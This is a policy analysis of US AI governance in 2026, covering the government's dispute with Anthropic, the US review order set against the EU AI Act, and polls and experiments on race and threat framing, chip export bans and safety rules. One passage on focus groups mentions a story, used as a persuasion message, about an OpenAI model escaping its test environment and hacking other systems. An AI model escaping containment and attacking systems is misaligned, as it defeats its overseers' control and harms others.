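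Hurel uses "capture" to mean that a government can shape what companies offer by negotiating with each one separately. (Sacks had accused Anthropic of the opposite, using fear to shape regulation in its own favour.) Hurel's prediction of capture has held up best. Anthropic promised the government earlier access and more help, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with Washington could have obstructed the company's planned stock market listing. But Anthropic was already working with some of the same agencies before June, and it has continued to fight the Pentagon in court. The government gained influence over Anthropic's releases but did not get the company to drop its limits on military use.

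### A secret threshold and a published law

Hurel contrasts Trump's order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | General-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting at 10^25 training operations |
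| **Who examines them** | NSA and other agencies | AI Office, or independent experts it appoints |
| **Access** | Preview of up to 30 days, by agreement | On a formal request that states its legal basis and reasons |
| **If a developer refuses** | No penalty in the order | Possible fines |

The EU's powers are formally stronger, since a developer can't simply decline. They are also easier to challenge, because the developer knows the rules and can go to court over them. But the Act as adopted didn't let the Commission enforce these powers until August 2026, so it doesn't show how a European regulator would have handled the June dispute. Hurel adds that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

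A reasonable argument for keeping the American threshold secret is that AI developers might design models to score just below the limit on a published hacking test, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the published export limits. But secrecy also prevents the public and rival companies from checking whether the NSA is treating everyone alike. The government could publish the procedure and the grounds for appeal while keeping the test questions classified.

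### More control without more rules

Security framing had increased the government's control over Anthropic, but race framing mostly helped the company's side in June by providing a reason to loosen some of that control. Danny Jenkins, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Fortune that anything that stopped technology from developing would leave the United States behind. The four House members were also worried about American competitiveness. When the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos, a department spokesman said it had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security.

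More state control did not always mean more caution. In March Hegseth punished Anthropic on national security grounds for limiting how the military could use its models, and in June Lutnick cited the same grounds to demand tighter limits on public use.

The administration did not want many new rules either. At the July hearing Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

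## Whether race and threat messages persuade the public

Howard Lutnick didn't need to persuade voters when he restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Congress has to pass any law on chip exports or AI safety, and its members have to win elections. If voters believe that AI is a race or that China is a threat, legislators have more freedom to act on that belief.

Public opinion tests securitisation theory's claims about the audience, but how directly depends on who the audience is. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, treated ordinary Americans as the audience for warnings about trade with China, and counted the issue as securitised once they accepted officials' account of a new threat. If the audience is instead decision-makers, voters matter only through their influence on them.

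A poll shows what people think but not why. Suppose 60% of voters want to stop chip sales to China after a year of politicians calling AI a race. The politicians may have persuaded the voters, or the voters may have distrusted China all along and the politicians may have been following them. Researchers can test whether a message changes opinions with an experiment, in which they show it to randomly chosen people and show the rest something neutral or nothing. The groups are alike on average beforehand, so if their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

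### The 2019 experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the best-known early experiment in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI is a research group on AI governance that was then part of Oxford University. They divided 2,000 Americans at random into four groups, one of which read no article. The others read one of these:

- **Pro-nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
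- **Risks of an arms race:** the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

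The pro-nationalist article had no detectable effect on either answer. Of the three articles, only the one with Musk's warning made a difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe don't say what the 27% is a percentage of, and the part of GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* that covers this experiment has no table of effects. Average agreement may have fallen by about a quarter, or by 0.27 of a point on the answer scale, which could be a smaller change.

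The result is also hard to interpret because Hawking's article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or perhaps the appeal to humanity weakened the warning. The result could also be luck, because three articles and two statements make six comparisons. Even if none of the articles worked, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one comparison being significant at the 5% level.

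Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people need to hear about the trade-off between military investment and cooperation. Most respondents didn't see one, since the correlation between their answers on the two policies was only −0.05, where −1 would mean they treated the policies as exact opposites. The correlation was −0.12 among those who read Musk's warning and −0.06 among those who read nothing. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

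The experiment cannot measure the effect of race framing itself, because even the group that read no article had seen it. Before the articles, the researchers told all 2,000 people that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The pro-nationalist article may have failed because such messages don't persuade people, or because the introduction had already persuaded everyone it could. The researchers also didn't ask about safety rules or export controls.

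### Experiments since then

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown the race argument to some people but not others and then measured their support for AI rules or chip controls. The closest studies varied something other than the race argument.

*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in October 2023 with 3,281 American adults. Everyone read the same warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was spying on Americans and could attack their power grids. Only the source varied: the warning was credited to a Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or non-partisan think tank. Respondents then rated six restrictions, such as banning social media platforms and prosecuting people who use banned foreign software.

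Overall, the think tank's politics made no significant difference. Democrats and Republicans differed in a few ways, but people didn't consistently follow their own party's think tank. As in Zhang and Dafoe's study, every group read the warning, so the effect of the warning itself is unknown.

The restriction most like an extraordinary measure was letting the president ignore Supreme Court decisions on national security. People who had just read the non-partisan warning gave it an average of 3.3 out of 7, below the midpoint. They gave an average of 4.8 to stricter limits on immigration from unfriendly countries, an ordinary policy that many of them may have wanted anyway.

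There is better evidence from China that talk of technological rivalry can change what people will accept. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) found in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* that reminding Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was strongest among men and people with a college education, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. However, the study measured only what people said they would share.

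*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports experiments in which American protectionism also reduced Chinese support for trade and for cooperation on technology. This fits the security dilemma, because measures that American officials consider defensive may make the Chinese public more eager for retaliation, although Chinese leaders don't need the public's permission to retaliate.

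Threat messages don't always make people want tougher measures. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford thesis that includes a survey experiment on Taiwan's chip industry, Singer (2024) concluded that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with them in technology. Bulman found almost the reverse in the United States, where people who feared conflict with China had become less supportive of tariffs, apparently because they thought trade made war less likely. That finding is a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that frightened voters will want to cut ties.

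In another experiment, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, an audience closer to policymaking than the general public. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), offices that received a story were 30% more engaged than those that received only basic information about the organisation. Some stories were about growing competition with China, and others were about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The 30% figure covers all the stories, not only those about China, and factual briefings worked just as well. Engagement meant actions such as clicking a link or registering for a webinar, which a legislator could do without agreeing with the message.

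*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) includes a randomised experiment on how candidates' AI policies affect their support. Respondents learned that a Democrat or a Republican in their district supported one of three policies, including limits on state AI laws, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state laws, but those in the six states studied closely were more hostile. The experiment varied the policy but not the argument for it, so it can't show whether mentioning China would have made the limits more popular.

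The same survey included a quotation from David Sacks, without naming him, about doing everything possible to help American companies win, removing red tape and building infrastructure. Only 35% of voters agreed and 21% disagreed, while the rest did neither. Because the quotation combined three ideas, voters who disagreed might have objected to any of them.

Focus groups suggest that events may persuade people better than race or threat framing. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious had liberals and conservatives turn dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. In the first round, warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei didn't convince conservatives. The second round replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal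 dial tests* (2026) describes a sizeable effect. But the script changed in other ways too and the groups were small, so whether the story caused the effect still needs to be tested in an experiment.

Some conservative men in these groups made the race argument themselves, worrying that American rules would not bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

### How many Americans want to win

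Polls on American leadership in AI seem to disagree. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, in which 72% gave American leadership at least a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND asked whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and answered with "a resounding yes".

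The two results are closer than they look. Another 34% of Pew's respondents said leadership was somewhat important, bringing the favourable share to 77%, compared with RAND's 72%. The gap looks larger because Pew emphasised people with strong views, while RAND's figure included those only slightly above the middle of its scale.

RAND's question does not fully support its conclusion, because a person can want their country to lead in AI, as they might want it to lead in medicine, without thinking that second place would be a disaster. The 37% who chose the top score, "critical to U.S. national interest", come closest to accepting a threat, but most respondents chose a lower score.

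In a May poll of 1,000 voters by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 32% said winning the AI race with China was very important and 18% said it was somewhat important. Respondents could also reject the idea of a race, and a quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. The summary puts the first two answers at 54% combined, but the chart and main text put them at 50%.

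That quarter is easy to miss when a poll assumes that countries are competing. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. Someone could agree with that and still reject the idea that only one country can win.

Opinions differ widely by party and age. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30. Democrats in the American Compass poll were more likely to say that AI is not a race (35%) than that winning it was very important (21%).

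Americans are also more likely to think that China is ahead in AI than that the United States is, although the leading models are American. In June 2026, 36% told Pew that China was ahead, 12% said the United States was, and a third were unsure. This belief is older than the recent speeches about a race. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 45% rated Chinese AI research above average, compared with 36% for American research.

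### When winning has a price

None of those questions covered what people would give up to lead in AI. Several other polls did, including a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) and the surveys in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

| Poll | Option for caution | Option for speed | Result |
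|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises | 62% to 20% |
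| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Looser rules | Majority for stricter rules |

More respondents chose caution than speed in every poll, but the margin varied a lot. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, while Change Research asked about strict rules. Support for speed was 9% in the Gallup survey, which didn't mention China in this question, and about 20% in the Fox poll, which did. The mention of China may not explain this gap of about 11 points, because the polls also differed in other ways. Gallup surveyed all adults, while Fox surveyed registered voters, and 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose one of the two answers.

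The April 2026 question is the most direct test because it included the consequence that opponents of regulation warn about, losing the lead. Most of the 2,702 voters still chose stricter rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But voters had to imagine what losing the lead would mean. A voter who pictures more Chinese apps on American phones will accept the loss more easily than one who pictures the Chinese army with better weapons. The poll is therefore good evidence against the ordinary race argument but much weaker evidence about Amodei's warning of military dominance.

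People can also find an argument convincing and still reject its conclusion. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides. On AI that makes important decisions about people, 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation. But 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% ended up wanting such AI to pass a government test before use.

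The programme had asked the same questions in March 2024, so its results show whether opinion changed. Support for the government test was 81% in 2024 and 79% in August 2025, just after the White House published its plan for winning the race. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell from 81% to 74%. One argument against the treaty was that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Such arguments may have had some effect on opinion about military questions, but there is no sign that they reduced support for rules at home.

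Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for people to favour safety automatically. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People picked safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap is much smaller than in Gallup's 80 to 9 result, partly because people were also weighing who would make the rules.

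The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and weakest in China, where it wasn't statistically significant. Respondents in most of the other countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry could explain this, although the researchers didn't test any message about it.

### Chip sales

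Restrictions on chips are popular with voters in both parties. In the American Compass poll, 58% of voters would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would allow sales of only less advanced chips and 9% would allow sales of the best. A month later, the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) found that 60–66% of 1,023 likely voters supported each of the three chip bills in Congress, while 13–15% were opposed.

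The questions were easy to agree with. The AI Policy Institute described the AI Overwatch Act as strengthening congressional oversight of exports and did not mention a ban on any chip. It also asked whether helping American companies sell more technology was a higher priority than restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security". Respondents chose restriction by 64% to 25%, but the dispute over chip sales is mostly about when national security requires restrictions.

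American Compass gave a fuller account of both sides, but it began by saying that the United States was far ahead in AI chips. It also had no "not sure" option, while 21–24% of the institute's respondents had no opinion on the bills, so some of the 58% may not have held a firm view.

American Compass asked people who wanted a complete ban which argument they found most compelling. The largest share, 44%, chose the argument that AI is dangerous and would be especially so in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while 17% chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. This suggests that support for the ban comes more from threat framing than from race framing, although people often choose a reason after they have reached a conclusion.

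Voters can support a ban and still want more economic cooperation with China. In the poll, taken shortly before Trump visited Beijing, voters wanted him to seek more cooperation rather than further separation, by 66% to 12%. Even those who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales wanted cooperation, by 55% to 24%.

### Who paid for the questions

Many of these polls come from organisations with a policy to promote. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, and the AI Policy Institute presents its results as a case for oversight. A coalition of musicians, actors and writers commissioned a poll which found that copyright protection was more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

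A poll's sponsor can get a helpful answer without falsifying anything, by choosing which alternative to offer respondents. In another June survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters wanted to ban local data centres when the only other choice was data centres with no AI rules. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the other choice was data centres with safety rules and job protections. Support for federal oversight of AI likewise ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. The 78% chose mandatory standards over no regulation at all, an option few people in Congress propose.

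Preemption is unpopular however pollsters ask. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes it, found 55% against the ten-year moratorium on state laws and 18% in favour (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, 2025). Its later poll found 57% against putting preemption in the defence bill and 19% in favour (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025). When the AI Policy Institute offered more choices, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but half would let states act only until Congress passed its own law. Many opponents of preemption might therefore accept it as part of a federal law with real safety rules.

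Sponsors with different aims have found the same general preference for caution, so their interests don't explain it. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. It had good reason to hope the public would favour speed, but 80% of respondents chose rules over speed.

### Whether policy has followed

These polls suggest that supporting tougher chip controls would be politically safe, but that invoking China would not make deregulation popular. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* similarly warned that telling voters to give up state protections to beat China, without offering federal ones, was "not a winning message".

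Policy has followed these attitudes only loosely. In May 2026, most voters wanted to ban AI chip sales to China, but congressional leaders agreed to put the chip bills in the defence bill only after the Nvidia scandal and the midterm elections. Public support may have made it easier for Republican leaders to change course, but it had existed for months before they did.

The White House has also gone against public opinion on safety rules. About a week after Trump created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, likely voters preferred mandatory reviews by 65% to 22%, according to the AI Policy Institute. The September Accord was voluntary too. Lundgren and Tallberg judged the American approach the least consistent with public preferences, including Americans' own.

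Congress's refusal to override state AI laws matched public opinion, but this doesn't show that voters caused it. The Institute for Family Studies says Americans were unaware of the moratorium on those laws when the House passed it, and senators had their own objections.

The gap may arise partly because policymakers differ from poll respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If the same is true of officials and their advisers, the race argument could persuade the White House while having little effect on the public.

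Public opinion leaves more room for a deal with Beijing than the popularity of a chip ban suggests, but not for one based on trust. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and China and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival government least. An American president would probably find it easier to defend an AI agreement that inspectors could check than one that relied on China's word.
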